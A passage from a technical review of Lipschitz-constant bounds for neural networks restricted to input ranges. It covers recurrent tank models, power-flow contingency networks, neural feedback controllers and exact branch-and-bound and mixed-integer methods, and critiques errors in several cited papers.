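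The paper attributes the 30% gap to errors that accumulate through "recursive bounding and local slope restrictions", rather than to a failure of the search. But recursive bounding can't explain the gap for the global bound, which doesn't use pre-activation intervals. That gap must come from treating every slope as independent, which allows combinations of slopes that no sequence produces.

Two kinds of impossible slope combination could account for it. The first arises from the biases. At length 1, h₀ is a free input with one coordinate per hidden neuron, so if Wₕ is invertible, some h₀ brings every pre-activation to 0 and every slope to 1. From step 2 onwards, the network produces the hidden state, and only the three new inflows can adjust the pre-activations. If there are more than three hidden neurons, the inflows generally cannot bring every pre-activation to 0, but the SDP still allows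 every slope to be 1. The second kind arises when paths cancel, as in tanh(2x) − tanh(x), and the SDP breaks the cancellation by giving the paths slopes that cannot occur together. A longer sequence has more paths that could cancel.

A cheap calculation could help tell these apart. With every slope set to 1, the network is linear and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of the matrix

[VWₕᴺ, VWₕᴺ⁻¹Wₓ, …, VWₕWₓ, VWₓ].

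The global RNN-SDP bound cannot be below this norm. If the bound is close to the norm, the gap comes mainly from slopes that cannot all be 1 at once, or from a poor search. If the bound is well above the norm, broken cancellation is the larger cause. Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not report the norm.

The search could also be stronger. For a given input sequence, the small perturbation that changes the output most is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian. One can compute this directly, so gradient ascent would only need to look for the sequence. If it still found nothing steeper from many more starting points, that would be stronger evidence that the relaxation is responsible.

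### Intervals that stay wide

The small gain may also be due to how RNN-SDP finds its intervals. Interval arithmetic multiplies the hidden-state box by the absolute values of the entries of Wₕ, which discards their signs and can hide the stability that training enforced.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, the bias is zero, and Wₕ rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9. Without any inflow, the hidden state shrinks by at least 10% per step, and its length is below 0.01 after 50 steps. But the absolute weights in each row add up to 1.27, so interval arithmetic bounds the first pre-activations by ±1.27. The box for the hidden state then narrows only to about ±0.73 and stays there. This keeps α at 0.47, although the true slopes approach 1.

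In this example, better intervals would raise α, but β would stay at 1 because 0 is always a possible pre-activation. Better intervals would therefore help only where paths cancel.

A related paper, *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026), computes linear bounds on an RNN's class scores over a small neighbourhood of an input sequence. These bounds are loosest when a pre-activation interval contains 0, and the error carries into all later steps. The method picks neurons that strongly affect the result, splits their intervals at 0, and recalculates the later steps for each half. It certifies the sequence only if every half passes. It processes the chosen neurons in time order so that early splits can tighten later intervals. On image and pen-stroke sequences, the method certified more cases than bounds without splitting but took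 longer to run.

Splitting at 0 would help a Lipschitz calculation for ReLU, since the neuron has a fixed slope in each half. For tanh, both halves contain the steepest point, so β stays at 1 in both. Lowering β elsewhere requires a separate middle piece around 0, where β is still 1. The bound can then improve only if holding one neuron near 0 forces others away from 0.

### Off-centre ranges

The tank experiment tested a single range, centred on 0. To show how much the choice of range matters, the table gives the one-neuron RNN's Lipschitz constant for long sequences when the inflow stays within different ranges. The RNN-SDP bound with input limits equals the true constant in every row, so each reduction in the bound reflects a real drop in the network's sensitivity.

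| Range of the inflow | β in the long run | Lipschitz constant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.548 | 12% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.419 | 33% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.298 | 52% |

The three ranges of width 0.5 give reductions of 0%, 12% and 33%, so location matters more than width here. For the range from 0.5 to 1, the first pre-activation interval contains 0 because h₀ could be negative. By step 2, the inflow has pushed the whole interval above 0. Its lower end then rises to 0.55, its value under a constant inflow of 0.5. The recurrence strengthens the effect because a steady inflow builds up a hidden state that moves the neuron further from its steepest point.

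A network with many neurons would probably gain less. Its neurons have different biases, so moving the range takes some of them away from their steepest points and brings others closer. Training also tends to use the neurons that respond within the range of the data. But if a plant always runs near full inflow and its network was trained on the whole range, the 1.1% from the centred range is a poor guide to what the narrower limits would achieve.

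### Limits on how fast inflows change

A valve takes time to open, so an operator may also know that an inflow cannot change by more than 0.1 per step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's procedure cannot use this limit, because it computes one step at a time and the inflow at any single step can still be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Even an exact calculation that used the limit on the rate of change might not give a tighter bound. In the one-neuron RNN, the steepest sequence is a constant inflow of 0, which satisfies any such limit. The limit also allows small, sudden perturbations, because a spike of 0.001 on a constant inflow changes it by far less than 0.1 per step.

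Such a limit does help if the network is steepest during rapid changes. Suppose one hidden neuron stores a copy of the previous inflow, and another detects surges by computing tanh(4(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − 2). The second neuron is steepest when the inflow has just risen by 0.5. If the inflow can change by at most 0.1, its pre-activation stays between −2.4 and −1.6, and its slope is at most about 0.15. The step-by-step procedure would instead give an interval from about −10 to 6 and leave β at 1. Keeping the benefit would require bounding each pre-activation over whole sequences, for example with linear bounds propagated back to all the inflows.

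Knowing the form of the perturbation can tighten the bound more than knowing the input ranges. Suppose a faulty sensor adds the same offset d to every inflow reading of the one-neuron RNN. Over 100 steps the perturbation has Euclidean norm 10d, so the Lipschitz constant of 0.625 bounds the change in the output by 6.25d. The actual change is at most 0.5d/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25d, a fifth of that. Making d the only perturbed input in the SDP can bound this change directly.

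### Is the global bound worth keeping?

Hamelbeck and Schiffer conclude that 1.1% is too little to justify giving up a globally valid guarantee and complicating the method. This is reasonable for their networks. The local bound would enlarge a certified perturbation by about 1%, but the certificate would no longer cover an inflow outside the range.

How often that happens depends on where the limits come from. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which proves stability for a gated type of RNN, says that inputs are customarily assumed to lie between −1 and 1, and that normalisation satisfies this assumption. But if the engineer sets the scale from the smallest and largest values in the training data, a later flood can produce a normalised inflow of 1.3. A pump's capacity is a firmer limit, provided the sensor works. A global bound holds in all these cases, and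 so does a bound that the architecture enforces, as in the sequence model *LipSSM* (2026).

An engineer can compute both the local and global bounds, use the smaller one while all inputs and perturbed inputs stay in range, and fall back on the global one otherwise. This requires solving a second SDP for each sequence length and checking the inputs. The extra work is hard to justify for a gain of 1%, but would probably be worthwhile for a gain of 33%, as in the off-centre example.

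Global guarantees can also restrict which networks one can train, which makes the preference for them harder to defend. The University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises a method by Frank, Shakib and Staab that requires an RNN to be stable only within a region of its state space. In numerical tests, the method identified systems that methods with a global stability condition could not. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's comparison does not cover this drawback, since all their networks had to satisfy ‖Wₕ‖ < 1 before they computed any bound.

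Limits on the hidden state can matter for stability even where they barely change a Lipschitz bound. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) chooses a minimum ratio of a neuron's output to its pre-activation, then finds the interval where it holds. For tanh, the ratio is at least 1/2 when the pre-activation is within about ±1.9. Like a larger α, this minimum limits how weakly the neuron can respond, which matters because too weak a response can also make a feedback loop unstable. The stability condition compares each state only with the equilibrium at 0, so it can prove that the system returns to 0 but does not bound the difference between two arbitrary sequences.

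In *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with closed-loop regional incremental ISS*, Ravasio, Farina and colleagues (2025) use both global and regional guarantees to design controllers for systems described by an RNN. These guarantees concern the difference between two trajectories.

RNN-SDP does not seem to have had a direct successor by October 2026, so the 1.1% figure is still based on one simulated plant, one type of network and one centred input range.

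## Power-flow models and feedback controllers

On the tank networks, lowering the Lipschitz bound by about 1% made little practical difference. But even a small reduction can make a proof succeed if the proof requires the bound to be below a fixed threshold, as some proofs that an iteration converges or a feedback loop is stable do. In both examples, the input set is a physical operating range.

### Predicting grid voltages after a line fails

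Grid operators check in advance whether the grid would survive the loss of any single transmission line. This contingency analysis requires the voltage at every bus (a node where lines, generators or loads connect) after each possible outage. To find these voltages, operators solve the AC power-flow equations, which are quadratic, again for each outage.

In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) train one network on the intact grid and reuse it for every outage. The network's input c holds two known quantities per bus, such as the active and reactive power at a load, and its output is the real and imaginary parts of all the voltages.

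The reuse is possible because removing a line has the same effect on the equations as keeping it and injecting extra power at its two ends. The extra power, δ(v), is exactly what the line would draw there at the voltages v. Since v is unknown, Rahman and colleagues start from a guess and repeat

vₜ₊₁ = F(c + δ(vₜ)),

where F is the network. If the voltages settle, they are the prediction for the grid without that line.

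Such an iteration can also oscillate or diverge. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, it converges to a unique solution if two conditions hold on a closed set of voltages:

- Self-mapping: a step never leads out of the set.
- Contraction: the step has a Lipschitz constant q below 1 on the set.

Each step then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most q. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes at most 10 steps if q = 0.5 and at most 66 if q = 0.9.

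### The ball of admissible inputs and the two SDPs

For the voltages, Rahman and colleagues use a ball of radius R = 0.5 around the flat profile, in which every voltage is 1 and all phase angles are 0. The inputs c lie in a ball of radius C around the values for an unloaded grid, with C taken from the test data. Because the network receives c + δ(v), they enlarge this second ball to the radius

C′ = C + 2√2 ȳR(1 + R),

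where ȳ is the largest admittance of any line. Admittance measures how readily a line carries current.

The voltages must be limited to a ball because δ is quadratic and has no finite global Lipschitz constant, even though the network does. On the ball, Rahman and colleagues bound δ's constant by 4|y| for a line with admittance y. Their printed proof gives a larger value, 4√2(1 + R)|y|, which is about 8.5|y| for R = 0.5. A direct estimate gives (2 + 2√2R)|y|, or 3.4|y| for the same R, so the stated constant is valid for this ball but could be 15% smaller.

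The first SDP applies the local version of LipSDP to the ball of radius C′ to bound the network's Lipschitz constant L(C′) there. If the network predicts the flat profile exactly, as Rahman and colleagues assume, its output stays within L(C′) · C′ of that profile. Self-mapping therefore holds if L(C′) ≤ R/C′.

The second SDP is used to show that the step is a contraction. A line outage changes at most four inputs, the active and reactive power at the line's two ends, so the SDP keeps only the corresponding columns of the first weight matrix and bounds the network's sensitivity Lₗ to those inputs. The step is a contraction if 4|y|Lₗ < 1. The pre-activation intervals must still allow for variation in all the inputs, because c ranges over its whole ball. This SDP must be solved once for each line.

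### Did the input range decide the outcome?

Rahman and colleagues tested the certificate on one grid, the standard IEEE case with 118 buses. Of its 186 lines, 177 can fail without splitting the grid. The network had two hidden layers of 118 neurons. The contraction test succeeded for all but three of the 177 lines, although they claim success for all 177 in the abstract. The iteration still converged for those three.

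The paper does not report bounds with global slopes alongside the local ones, so we cannot tell whether restricting the range changed the outcome for any line. Solving the second SDP again with α = 0 and β = 1 for every neuron would show this.

The slope bounds they print are also wrong for a ReLU neuron that might switch between inactive and active. For a pre-activation interval from l to u, they give β = u/(u − l), the slope of the line joining the two ends of the graph. On the interval from −1 to 1 this is 0.5, but ReLU has slope 1 between 0 and 1. Hashemi and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this step, give the correct value, β = 1. If every interval in both hidden layers were centred on 0, the printed β would make the SDP return a quarter of the valid bound, and a line with a computed constant above 0.25 would have no valid certificate. The printed formula for the size of δ also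 has 1 − R where the proof has 1 + R, which would make the intervals too narrow. These errors affect the results only if the code also contains them.

Rahman and colleagues also check the self-mapping condition incorrectly, comparing L(C′) with the contraction constants instead of with R/C′. For R = 0.5, R/C′ is at most 1/(4.24ȳ), which is stricter than the contraction threshold of 1/(4|y|) for any line. With valid slope bounds, the optimal bound on L(C′) is never below the one on Lₗ, because the second SDP, which bounds Lₗ, covers fewer perturbations and narrower intervals. If the self-mapping condition held, all 177 lines would therefore have passed the contraction test. Three did not, so the condition must fail, and convergence is observed but not proven. Using each line's own admittance in place of ȳ would relax the condition for weaker lines.

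The voltage ball may also be too small. If all 118 voltages deviate equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to deviate by only 0.046, equivalent to a phase angle of 2.6 degrees. Angles in a loaded transmission grid are often larger. If the solution lies outside the ball, no bound on the network can prove self-mapping.

### Convergence without a Euclidean contraction

For a synthetic Texas grid with 6,717 buses, Rahman and Kekatos (2026), in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, replaced the SDPs, which they describe as computationally demanding and potentially too conservative, with an analysis of linearised power-flow equations. Each step of the linearised iteration multiplies the error in the voltage angles by a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue. When power is sent between the two ends of the line whose loss is being analysed, this eigenvalue is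 the share that flows through the line itself. It is below 1 whenever the power has another route, so the iteration converges. This argument doesn't guarantee convergence for the trained network, but in their tests the iteration converged for every line whose loss leaves the grid connected.

The linear model also shows that the Euclidean contraction test can fail even when the iteration converges. One example is a ring of ten buses joined by identical lines, with a line removed next to the reference bus, whose angle is fixed. Before its removal, that line carries 90% of the power sent between its two ends, and the nine lines on the other route carry 10%, so errors eventually shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. But a unit error in the angle at the non-reference end of the removed line becomes errors of 0.9, 0.8, and so on down to 0.1 at the nine non-reference buses. The Euclidean norm of these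 errors is 1.69, so the step's Lipschitz constant exceeds 1. Restricting the inputs can't lower this constant, because a linear map is equally sensitive everywhere.

Tracking only the voltages at the line's two ends does help. The correction δ depends only on those voltages, so it is enough to show that they converge. In the ring, this leaves a single unknown angle and a constant of exactly 0.9. For the neural network, it would mean keeping only four output rows, along with the four input columns, in the second SDP. This change cannot raise the bound and may lower it. Rahman and colleagues could make it without altering the rest of their method.

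### Why a feedback loop must keep its own range

A neural controller forms a similar loop. The network takes in the state x of a physical system, called the plant, and computes an action u, which affects the next state. *Data driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) describes quadratic constraints on the activation functions, which LipSDP is based on, as a prominent way to prove that such loops are stable.

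Consider a plant with one state whose value grows by 20% per step unless the controller acts, and a controller that subtracts tanh(x):

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − tanh(xₜ).

The global slope bounds of 0 and 1 allow the controller to have slope 0, which means it does not react. The state would then grow, so these bounds cannot prove stability. On a limited range from −b to b, the smallest slope of tanh is positive and occurs at ±b. If this slope exceeds 0.2, the growth factor is below 1 and the loop is provably stable. This holds for b up to 1.44.

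Slope bounds compare any two states, but stability only requires comparing each state with the equilibrium at 0. The ratio tanh(x)/x is the slope of the line from the origin to the graph, and on the range it is at least tanh(b)/b. This lower bound, called a local sector bound, exceeds 0.2 for b up to almost 5. That is close to the true limit, since from x = 5.1 the state grows to 5.12 and never returns. The slope test is still tight for comparing pairs of states, because two neighbouring states near x = 2 move apart for a while, even though both eventually return to 0.

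In this example, every state in the range moves closer to 0, so the state can never leave the range. With two or more state variables, the state can leave. For example, a moving object can start within its position limit and pass it one step later. The slope bounds then no longer apply, so the proof does not cover later steps. The assumed range must therefore be one that the closed-loop state never leaves once inside it.

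An invariant set is one that the state never leaves after entering. To find one, engineers look for a matrix P with positive eigenvalues such that the function V(x) = xᵀPx does not increase in any step that starts within the assumed range. The points with V(x) ≤ γ form an ellipsoid. If γ is small enough for the ellipsoid to fit inside the range, the slope bounds hold at every point of the ellipsoid. A step from any of these points does not increase V, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid, and by induction so is every later state. If V strictly decreases in every step that starts away from the equilibrium, the state also converges to the equilibrium.

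V(x) is the square of a weighted length, and the SDP chooses the weights. The contraction test for the power grid lacks this flexibility because it uses the ordinary Euclidean length.

### The double integrator

Hashemi and colleagues applied this method to a modified double integrator, a plant with a position p and a velocity v:

pₜ₊₁ = 1.2(pₜ + vₜ) + uₜ and vₜ₊₁ = 1.2vₜ + 0.5uₜ.

The allowed states have p and v between −5 and 5, and u must lie between −1 and 1. The controller is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output, trained on 6,284 random states to imitate model predictive control.

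They take a box in which both states lie between −ε and ε, compute the pre-activation intervals and slope bounds, and solve an SDP for P. The condition on V has to hold on the whole box because the ellipsoid depends on P, which isn't known until the SDP is solved. Bisection gives the largest ε for which a suitable P exists. The ellipsoid extends to √(γ(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) in coordinate i, so the largest one that fits in the box has γ equal to the smaller of the two values ε²/(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

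The result was ε = 0.669. The box covers 1.8% of the area of allowed states, and the ellipsoid inside it covers less.

Without the range restriction, there would be no certificate. With slope bounds of 0 and 1 for every neuron, the SDP has to allow a controller that never reacts. The velocity then grows by 20% per step, so no P can work. The local calculation succeeds only if enough ReLU neurons stay on throughout the box, which requires nonzero biases. Without them, every first-layer pre-activation would take both signs in any box around 0, however small, and the SDP would again have to allow a controller that never reacts.

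The allowed half-width of 5 is a poor reference for judging the certificate's accuracy. If the velocity exceeds 2.5, even u = −1 cannot stop it from growing. For a square box to be invariant, its half-width ε must be smaller still. From the corner where p = v = ε, the next position is 2.4ε + u. Even with u = −1, this is at most ε only if ε ≤ 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714, so no controller that respects its limits can keep a larger square box invariant.

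The certificate may still be far from exact. The certified set is an ellipsoid, and other shapes could be larger, because a state whose position and velocity have opposite signs is easier to bring back. The slope bounds are also stricter than necessary. Hashemi and colleagues constrain every pair of states in the box, although the condition on V compares each state only with 0. Sector bounds around the equilibrium could narrow the range for neurons that might switch. The largest feasible box also may not contain the largest ellipsoid, since a slightly smaller box leaves more freedom in choosing P.

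### Local sector bounds on a pendulum

In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) use sector bounds for this purpose. If the equilibrium is not at 0, they measure the slopes from the equilibrium's point on the activation function's graph and call the resulting bounds offset sectors.

They also choose the range differently. Instead of a box of states, they set limits on the first layer's pre-activations and obtain the later intervals by interval arithmetic. For an equilibrium at 0 and limits ±d, the condition that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 respects the limit for a neuron with weight row w is

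wP⁻¹wᵀ ≤ d².

One can write this as a matrix inequality linear in P, so a single SDP enforces both the condition on V and the fit of the ellipsoid. Reducing d tightens the sectors but leaves less room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values for d and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

One example uses a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to balance a pendulum upright. The network's biases are set to zero to keep the equilibrium at 0, which is harmless for tanh because it is nearly linear around 0. The first layer's pre-activations are limited to ±0.1, where the smallest sector slope is 0.997.

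The analysis also assumes a range for the angle, because gravity acts through sin θ. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), θ − sin θ is between 0 and 0.087θ. The motor adds a third range-dependent sector. It delivers at most 0.7 Nm, so if the network could request 1.4 Nm, the motor might deliver as little as half the requested torque. The resulting ellipsoid satisfies all the assumed ranges.

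The global sectors would fail here too, because they allow a controller that never reacts, and an upright pendulum falls without control. Part of the restriction is physical, since gravity exerts a torque of 0.736 sin θ Nm on this pendulum. The motor therefore cannot hold it beyond 72 degrees, and the certificate covers at most 42 degrees.

Shapes other than ellipsoids are also possible. For a similar pendulum with a stronger motor, *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) replaces V with a fourth-order polynomial and limits the two states to ±0.3 and ±1.4. Yin and colleagues instead refine the description of the neurons with constraints that link each neuron's values at successive time steps, and apply them to a controller for a vehicle's lateral position. These constraints add one row to P per neuron, so the pendulum's network would need 64 more rows.

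### Recent work on feedback systems

Local slopes are not standard in the feedback literature of 2026. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* assumes slopes between 0 and 1 for all pairs of inputs. Its guarantees therefore need no invariant set, and the dimensions of its final control conditions depend only on the widths of the last two layers. However, these conditions must hold even if the network's output never changes, so the framework cannot certify a plant that only the network stabilises, such as the double integrator, unless one first adds a separate stabilising controller.

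Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, also use global slopes, although their states have natural limits. Their controller sets heating and cooling targets for eight zones, whose temperatures should stay between 20 and 26 °C. They record simulated operation and use Lipschitz constants to bound how far the next temperatures can deviate from those at a similar recorded state. The bound on this deviation is

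r = 0.997 °C,

which is below half the width of the comfort band, 3 °C. They report the difference of 2.003 °C as the safety margin.

The network contributes 0.332 °C to r. This is the product of its LipSDP bound (8.298), the building's sensitivity to the targets (13.517) and the assumed distance to the nearest recorded state (0.00296). Replacing the LipSDP bound with the product of layer norms, 19.767, would give r = 1.46 °C, which still passes this test. A network bound of zero would leave r at 0.665 °C. Local slopes could improve the margin, but they aren't needed to pass.

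A second condition, which depends more closely on r, is that the recorded temperatures must stay at least r from the edges of the band, between about 21 and 25 °C. Ziadi and colleagues cite a plot in which the temperatures stay between 20 and 26 °C, which is not enough.

The recorded data also don't show that the whole safe range is covered. Ziadi and colleagues measure coverage by the largest distance from any recorded state to its nearest neighbour. For the numbers 0, 0.1, 9.9 and 10, this distance is 0.1, but 5 is 4.9 away from the nearest number. Covering the eight temperature ranges at the stated distance of 0.0107 °C would require more than 10²¹ states, but a simulated year has only 52,560 steps. They also estimate the building's Lipschitz constants from observed ratios, which can miss the steepest response. The result supports safety near the simulated trajectories but doesn't prove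 that the safe set is invariant.

### Inputs outside the assumed range

Real systems do leave their usual ranges. Idaho National Laboratory attributes multiple failures to the software failure behind the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and to a 2019 denial-of-service attack on the western grid. *Contingency analysis with warm starter using probabilistic graphical model* notes that cyberattacks can involve many more simultaneous outages than the one or two that operators usually study.

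A certificate for single outages does not extend to outages of several lines. The power corrections for the lines add up, so the network's input can leave the enlarged ball. Even if the ball is large enough, the contraction constants can also add up. Two lines that each pass with a constant of 0.6 have a combined bound of 1.2, which is too large to guarantee contraction. Rahman and colleagues leave multiple outages to future work.

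As with the tanks, one can check at run time whether the inputs are in range and fall back on the global bound if they are not. This works if the global bound is finite and small enough to be useful. In the power-flow application, a conventional solver is an even simpler fallback, since it took only about 0.5 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.22 for the network on a graphics processor. One can also insert the predicted voltages into the power-flow equations and measure the error, even without a convergence proof.

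Another option is to clip each input to its range before the network receives it. Clipping to a box never increases the distance between two inputs, so the clipped network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L(X), even for inputs outside X. For tanh(x + 2) with x clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the global constant falls from 1 to 0.42. The output can still be wrong, because the network receives an inflow of 1.3 as 1. The system should therefore report when it clips an input.

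Neither measure is enough for the double integrator or the pendulum. The global calculation gives no guarantee for either system, and clipping the network's input does not bring the plant's state back into range. Both need a backup controller with its own certificate, or a safe way to shut down. The monitor should check whether the state is still in the ellipsoid, not just in the box, because the guarantee does not cover states near the box's corners. It also has to act early, because no controller within the limits on u can recover the double integrator once its velocity exceeds 2.5.

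A range monitor also misses false readings that fall within the normal range. Suppose the sensor of the one-state plant from before sticks at 0 when x = 1. The controller then does nothing, and after nine steps the state is 5.16, beyond recovery even if the sensor starts working again. An alarm that compares each reading with a model's prediction from the previous reading would go off only at the first false reading, when the model predicts 1 but the sensor reads 0. After that, the model also predicts 0, so the alarm must stay on once triggered, or a second sensor must measure the state independently.

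## Exact constants on small networks

Nobody computed the true Lipschitz constants of the trained image classifiers, tank models or power-flow networks, so the real fall in their sensitivity could only be estimated. For small networks, exact algorithms can compute the true constant. The result contains no relaxation slack, so any drop on a smaller input set is a real fall in sensitivity.

### One Jacobian per linear region

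A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The on/off patterns of its neurons divide the input space into polyhedra, called linear regions, and the Jacobian is constant within each one. For a convex set X, L(X) is the largest Jacobian norm among the regions that overlap X. There are usually too many regions to check one by one, but an algorithm can rule out most of them in groups.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, does this by branch and bound. The algorithm extends LipBaB, a 2021 method for ReLU networks, to any continuous piecewise linear network. It keeps a list of polyhedra that cover X, each with an upper bound on the constant there. For a ReLU network, it repeats these steps:

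1. Take the polyhedron with the largest upper bound.
2. Go to the first layer that still has an undecided neuron, meaning one that could be on or off in this polyhedron. Split the polyhedron where that neuron switches. All earlier layers are linear here, so the split is a single linear inequality on the input.
3. Drop any piece that contains no inputs, and check whether the split also decides other neurons.
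4. If a piece has no undecided neurons left, compute its Jacobian norm, which is exact. Otherwise, let each undecided slope range from 0 to 1, find the largest absolute value that each Jacobian entry could take, and use the norm of the matrix of these values as an upper bound.
5. Discard every piece whose upper bound is no larger than the best exact value so far.

The search ends when no remaining upper bound exceeds the best exact value. If it stops earlier, it still gives valid lower and upper bounds.

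The algorithm needs only one split to find the exact constant of f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x + 1). The slope is 0 below −1, −1 between −1 and 0, and 2 above 0, so the constant is 2, whereas LipSDP gives 3. At the start, either neuron can be on or off, and the algorithm's upper bound is also 3. It then splits at x = 0. On the positive side both neurons are on, so the slope is exactly 2. On the negative side the first neuron is off and the slope lies between −1 and 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. Because this is less than 2, the algorithm can discard the negative side without finding where the second neuron switches.

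A smaller input set overlaps fewer regions and leaves fewer neurons undecided at the start. If x lies between 1 and 2, this example needs no split.

### A wine-quality network on shrinking boxes

Splittgerber tested the effect of restricting the inputs on a network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. (One table caption names a bike-sharing dataset instead, but the bike-sharing networks have 13 inputs.) The wine network has two hidden layers of 24 neurons each. Its activation function, GroupSort, sorts the pre-activations within each pair of neurons. Each of the 24 pairs has two possible orders, so there are up to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations.

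| Range of every input | Exact constant | Fall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4.23 | – | 377 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 0% | 365 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 3% | 136 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 15% | 40 s |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 22% | 5.1 s |

The entire 22% drop is a real fall in sensitivity. A version of LipSDP for GroupSort gives a global bound of 4.70. Replacing that bound with the exact local constant of 3.32 would give a reduction of 1.38, of which 0.91 is the real fall in sensitivity and 0.47 is slack in the LipSDP bound.

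How realistic these boxes are is unclear, because the paper does not give the scaling of the wine measurements. If each measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is common, the smallest box is far too narrow to be an operating range. If the measurements are also independent and normally distributed, only about one wine in a trillion would fall inside it, and about 1.5% would fall inside the box from −1 to 1. A box that held most wines would have to be wider than ±1, where the constant has already reached its global value, so knowing the range of the data would not lower the constant. If the measurements were not scaled, even the ±1 box would contain no wine, since a wine's pH is about 3.

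Exact computation soon becomes too slow. It did not finish in 12 hours on a ReLU network of the same size. On a bike-sharing ReLU network with hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 neurons, it took 11 hours, and on the GroupSort counterpart it was still running after 24 hours.

Sampling gradients is faster, but it can miss the steepest region and greatly underestimate the constant. Splittgerber also computed gradients at 5 million grid points to give the search a starting lower bound. On a smaller wine network, with two hidden layers of 12 ReLU neurons, this bound was 1.677, close to the true constant of 1.74. On the GroupSort network in the table, it was only 1.629, while the true constant was 4.23. With 11 inputs, a grid of 5 million points has only about four values per input.

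### A LipSDP value below the true constant

For the smaller ReLU wine network, one variant of LipSDP returned 1.30, but the true constant is 1.74. The sampled gradient of 1.677 also rules out 1.30 as an upper bound, without relying on ExLipBaB. The same variant returned 5,895 on the bike-sharing ReLU network, where the true constant is 10,802.

This variant, LipSDP-Network, adds multipliers that couple different neurons. Splittgerber calls the value of 1.30 implausible but does not explain it. Solver problems may have contributed, but the variant has a known flaw that can produce values this low. LipSDP-Neuron, the sound variant with one multiplier per neuron, gave 1.84 on the same wine network.

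The coupled variant assumes that slope restriction also holds for the difference between two neurons. For ReLU, this would mean

(Δa₁ − Δa₂)(Δu₁ − Δu₂) − (Δa₁ − Δa₂)² ≥ 0.

Suppose a change of input raises neuron 1's pre-activation from 0 to 1 and neuron 2's from −2 to −1. Both pre-activations rise by 1, so Δu₁ − Δu₂ = 0. Only neuron 1's output changes, so Δa₁ − Δa₂ = 1, and the left side is −1. The inequality fails because slope restriction applies to two points on the activation function's graph. This example involves four points, two for each neuron, and the neurons can be on parts of the graph with different slopes.

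The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both pre-activations always change by Δx, so the false inequality becomes −(Δa₁ − Δa₂)² ≥ 0, which would mean that the output never changes. LipSDP-Network therefore gives an invalid bound of 0, while LipSDP-Neuron gives the correct value of 1. Knowing that x lies between −1 and 2 doesn't help, because both neurons can still switch.

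The flaw also affects results that look plausible. Splittgerber's LipSDP value for a ReLU network trained to predict the age of abalones was 11.22, almost equal to the exact 11.21. That value also came from the coupled variant, so it is not good evidence that sound LipSDP bounds are tight. LipSDP-Neuron's bound could be higher.

### The same question as a mixed-integer program

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses an optimisation solver instead of a purpose-built search. Its method, LipMIP, accepts any bounded input set described by linear inequalities, such as a box. It finds the constant by solving a mixed-integer program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some unknowns must be whole numbers. To keep the problem linear, LipMIP measures input changes by the largest change in any coordinate or the sum of the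 absolute changes, instead of by Euclidean length.

The unknowns include the input x, the entries of the gradient, and a variable a for each neuron that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. To link a to the neuron's pre-activation u, suppose u lies between l < 0 and h > 0 over the input set. The constraint

l(1 − a) ≤ u ≤ ha

forces a = 1 when u is positive and a = 0 when u is negative.

The chain rule also multiplies gradient entries by a. If an entry g lies between p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, the constraints

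pa ≤ z ≤ qa and g − q(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ g − p(1 − a)

ensure that z = ag. For a = 0 the first pair gives z = 0, and for a = 1 the second pair gives z = g. The solver then looks for the input and on/off pattern with the largest gradient norm.

The limits l, h, p and q come from interval calculations over the input set. Wide intervals loosen the bound in LipSDP but only slow the search in LipMIP, where the whole-number requirement keeps the answer exact. A smaller input set speeds up this search by fixing more of the on/off variables in advance.

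The constraints linking a to u in the paper's appendix differ from the ones above and are wrong. For example, they would exclude every pre-activation between −1 and 0. The code probably doesn't have this error, since LipBaB found the same constants as LipMIP in three tests by Shi and colleagues.

At u = 0 the program allows either value of a, so it can return too large a constant if several neurons switch at the same input. For example, both neurons of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) switch at x = 0. The program can treat the first as on and the second as off there, which gives 3 instead of the true constant, 2. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences with a condition called general position, and prove that almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies it. Networks without biases usually violate it, because all their pre-activations are zero at the origin.

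### Measured gaps to the exact constant

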